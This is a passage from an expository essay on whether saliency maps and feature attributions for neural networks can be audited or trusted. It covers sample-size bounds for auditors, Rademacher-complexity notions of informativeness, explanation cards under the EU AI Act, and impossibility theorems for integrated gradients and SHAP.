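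The formula can be too pessimistic because locality depends only on the smallest region. If only 1% of applicants have tiny regions, the auditor could ignore them and change the explainability loss by at most one percentage point.

The second theorem is a lower bound. For any auditor and almost any data distribution, there is a network and an explanation method with locality λ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, unless the number of inputs exceeds

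c₀ / (ε·λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances and must be below 1/48, γ must be below 1/3, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. For small ε, the required number is nearly proportional to 1/λ, as in the upper bound.

The auditor needs several inputs in the same region, because combining single inputs from many regions isn't enough. Suppose the explanation for every region is that all applicants in it are approved. In one world, 20% of the applicants in every region are refused. In another, half the regions have no refusals and the other half have 40%. With γ = 0.3, the explainability loss is 0 in the first world and 0.5 in the second. If the auditor has one applicant from each region, she can't tell the worlds apart, because she sees 20% refusals in both. With two applicants per region, she can, because both are refused in 4% of regions in the first world and 8% in the second.

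The proof uses harder pairs of worlds that look identical until some region contains m inputs, where m grows as the tolerance shrinks. If the regions are equally large and don't overlap, this takes roughly λ^(−(1 − 1/m)) records. For m = 2 that is the square root of 1/λ, as in the birthday problem. As m grows, the number of records needed approaches 1/λ.

The constants in the proof make the lower bound much weaker in moderate dimensions. With a tolerance of 0.01 and λ = 3⁻¹⁹, the bound rules out only audits with fewer than about 84,000 records, compared with about 10⁴⁰ at λ = 3⁻⁹⁹.

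Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove the lower bound for constant classifiers on boxes, the form that Anchors uses. Gradient explanations use linear classifiers on balls. The difference in classifiers is probably unimportant, because a constant classifier is a special case of a linear one. The shape of the region matters more, because the proof tiles the data with boxes and gives every point in a box the same region, whereas each gradient explanation has its own ball, and these balls overlap. The upper bound holds for regions of any shape, but the lower bound would need a separate proof for gradients.

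An earlier test, which doesn't use regions, comes from *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022). It measures faithfulness partly by consistency, meaning whether inputs with identical explanations also get identical predictions. This works for rules that many people share. The test doesn't help with plain gradients if every input has a different gradient, which seems to be common, since no two test images shared a linear region in the MNIST network.

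Li and colleagues found that small neighbourhoods also weaken guarantees for methods that fit their surrogates to a shared sample of real data. Their bound on how much worse the surrogates do on new data contains a factor ρ, which measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. With m training examples, ρ ranges from 1, when all the neighbourhoods are the same, to √m, when none overlap. For linear surrogates, the bound is typically proportional to ρ/√m. In a simple setting with 10,000 examples, neighbourhoods that each hold 1% of the data give ρ = 10, so ρ/√m is 0.1. If each neighbourhood holds only about one example, ρ/√m is 1 and more data do not improve the guarantee.

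Even a successful audit is a weak test of a saliency map, because it compares only labels, and a map with every sign reversed can pass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a low loss necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

### What a true explanation reveals

Suppose the applicant trusts the lender and the gradient is correct. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (formerly *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*), Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether she has learned anything about the network beyond its prediction for her. They call an explanation informative if it restricts what the functions she still considers possible could predict.

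The formal definition in the original version starts with a class F of functions that she considers possible before seeing anything. Once she knows the prediction f(x₀), she can discard every function with a different value at x₀. The rest form the class F_predict. The explanation lets her discard those that would have a different explanation at x₀, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is informative if

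R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict),

where R_n is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels:

R_n(F) = E[max over g in F of (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢ·g(xᵢ)].

We compute the complexity of F by drawing n random inputs x₁ to x_n, tossing a coin to give each a label σᵢ of 1 or −1, and finding the function in F whose outputs best match the labels. The complexity is the average quality of this match over many draws.

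The gradient is highly informative if the model is known to be linear. Suppose the model is a linear function of one feature between −1 and 1. Its slope is also between −1 and 1, and its prediction at 0 is 0. The complexity of this set of functions is how well the best of them matches a random label of −1 or 1, on average. For one input x drawn uniformly at random, the best function has slope 1 or −1, depending on the label, and achieves |x|, which averages 0.5. If the applicant also learns the slope, only one function remains. It matches the label as often as it mismatches it, so the complexity falls to 0.

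Among all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, it is uninformative. Günther and colleagues prove this by altering a function close to x₀, and the argument can be put in four steps:

1. Draw the n random inputs and their labels. If the data have a density, none of the inputs is exactly x₀, so a small ball around x₀ contains none of them.
2. Take any function g in F_predict that fits the random labels well.
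3. Replace g with f very near x₀ and blend smoothly back to g before the edge of the ball. The new function is differentiable and stays between −1 and 1.
4. The new function has the same value and gradient at x₀ as f, so it belongs to F_explain. It equals g at all n inputs, so it fits the random labels equally well.

Therefore, for every function consistent with the prediction, there is one that is also consistent with the gradient and makes the same predictions on the sample. The two classes of functions have the same complexity. The blending can be repeated at any finite number of explained inputs, so pooling gradients from many applicants doesn't help either.

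Günther and colleagues expect similar results for gradients smoothed over small neighbourhoods. With two or more features, integrated gradients is also uninformative among all differentiable functions, although they suggest it might behave differently because its path covers more of the space. The path is a line with no volume, so random inputs almost never fall on it, and the same blending can replace g with f in a thin tube around the path without changing g at the sampled inputs.

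Limiting both the gradient's length and the function's curvature prevents the blending. Limiting the length to some α isn't enough, because the function can still turn sharply. If the gradient can change by at most β per unit of distance, changing it by Δ takes a distance of at least Δ/β. Some random inputs will fall within that distance, and the known gradient limits the function's values there. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative when both limits hold. Similarly, gradients are informative among polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients, though not among all polynomials.

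"Uninformative" here refers only to what the applicant can infer about other inputs. A correct gradient still gives the exact rate of change at x₀. Whether a map is uninformative also depends on what she already knows. Few networks in use behave like arbitrary differentiable functions, and if training reliably produced smooth ones, someone who knew that could learn more from a gradient. But she would also need to know how smooth the network is, which the map doesn't show.

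"Informative" can likewise mean very little in practice, because even a tiny reduction in complexity counts. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say what value of β makes an explanation useful. For the standard CIFAR-100 network in the previous section, a limit on curvature would make the gradient formally informative, but probably no other real photograph is close enough for the gradient to help.

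### Certifying a neighbourhood

The provider can make an explanation informative by adding facts the reader doesn't know. Günther and colleagues propose publishing a radius r and a bound δ on how much the gradient changes within the ball of radius r around x₀. These limit curvature, which rules out functions that bend sharply near x₀. The ball has positive local mass, so the restriction applies to some real inputs.

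Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, turn this idea into a document for the person affected. One card advises a refused loan applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. It states that this advice holds as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and that changes to her job or number of dependants could alter the decision. The paper proves that a stable region makes two kinds of explanation informative: counterfactuals, which give a nearby input with a different decision, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. It doesn't produce a card for gradients.

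A card accompanying a gradient map could state which output the map explains, the radius around the input within which the linear approximation is meant to hold, its largest error within that radius, and the share of real applicants who fall inside it. If the radius were tiny, an applicant would at least know that the map doesn't apply to the changes she could make.

But the card is only as reliable as the company that writes it. An applicant who doubts the map has equal reason to doubt the radius, and there are too few past decisions on similar applicants to check either. Certification helps with a complicated network when the provider is honest, but if the provider may not be, someone has to check the certificate against the network.

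The 2026 paper suggests that cards could help companies comply with Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Günther and colleagues say the requirements for these systems start to apply on 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, gives 2 August 2026 for provisions of the Act that its recent amendment did not postpone. Neither gives a separate date for Article 86, so they leave it unclear whether applicants can already use the right.

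### When the attributions must add up

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two functions are the sums of its attributions for each. For a sufficiently rich class of models, such as neural networks, a reader of these attributions can, in the worst case, do no better than random guessing about how the model behaves near the input.

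The two-ReLU network shows how this happens. At (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), its integrated gradients are (1/3, 2/3), and raising x₁ slightly lowers the score. Now add this term to the score:

−4·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 8·ReLU(x₁ − 1.5).

The term depends only on x₁ and is zero at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2, so its attributions are zero for both features. By linearity, the new network's attributions remain (1/3, 2/3). The score at (2, 1) is also unchanged. But raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.9 in the original network and raises it from 1 to 1.3 in the new one.

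A reader who sees only the attributions must treat both networks the same way. If she predicts a rise with probability p, she is right about the new network with probability p and about the original with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the map and tossed a coin.

This worst case doesn't show that integrated gradients misleads readers about most trained networks. If the whole path lies in one linear region, for example, a reader can still recover the correct slopes, but without access to the network, she can't tell whether it does.

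The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or gradient times input, because they aren't complete. It also doesn't apply to the entropy-regularised variant of integrated gradients, which is complete but isn't linear because it squares the derivatives. In the example, the plain gradient is (−1, 1) for the original network and (3, 1) for the new one, so it correctly distinguishes them.

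A method to which this theorem doesn't apply can still be unreliable over larger changes. Adding another ReLU that switches on at x₁ = 2.1 would leave the gradient at (2, 1) unchanged but could reverse the score's direction once x₁ passes 2.1. If it did, the plain gradient would mislead the reader about a change of 0.5, just as integrated gradients did about a change of 0.1.

### What access to the network changes

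The data limits arise because outsiders have to wait for real inputs to fall in the region, whereas someone who can run the network can create as many as she needs there. About 740 random points from the region are enough to estimate, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence, the share that the surrogate mislabels. That number is the same for 2 features as for 150,000, and for a region of any size. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing needs a third party with more access to the model, but they leave open what kind of access would be enough.

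Testing on artificial points measures something slightly different from local loss, which is about real inputs. The difference can be large over a large region if the network behaves erratically on unrealistic inputs. The auditor also needs to know that she is testing the same network that made the decisions, and that it doesn't treat her test inputs differently from real applications.

If the network returns its scores, the auditor can do without the saliency map. She can change each feature slightly, one at a time, and recover the plain gradient from d + 1 queries for d features, or 25 for a credit application with 24 features. For larger changes, she can query the network with the changed input and read the score. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. If the network returns only labels, she can still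 search for nearby inputs where the decision changes, but she needs more queries to learn anything about the direction of the effects.

However, no finite number of queries can prove that a surrogate is accurate everywhere in a ball, because a differentiable function could have a narrow spike between any two of the points the auditor tested. To rule that out, she needs either the network's weights or a limit on its curvature. With the weights of a ReLU network, she can calculate a radius within which the surrogate is exact.
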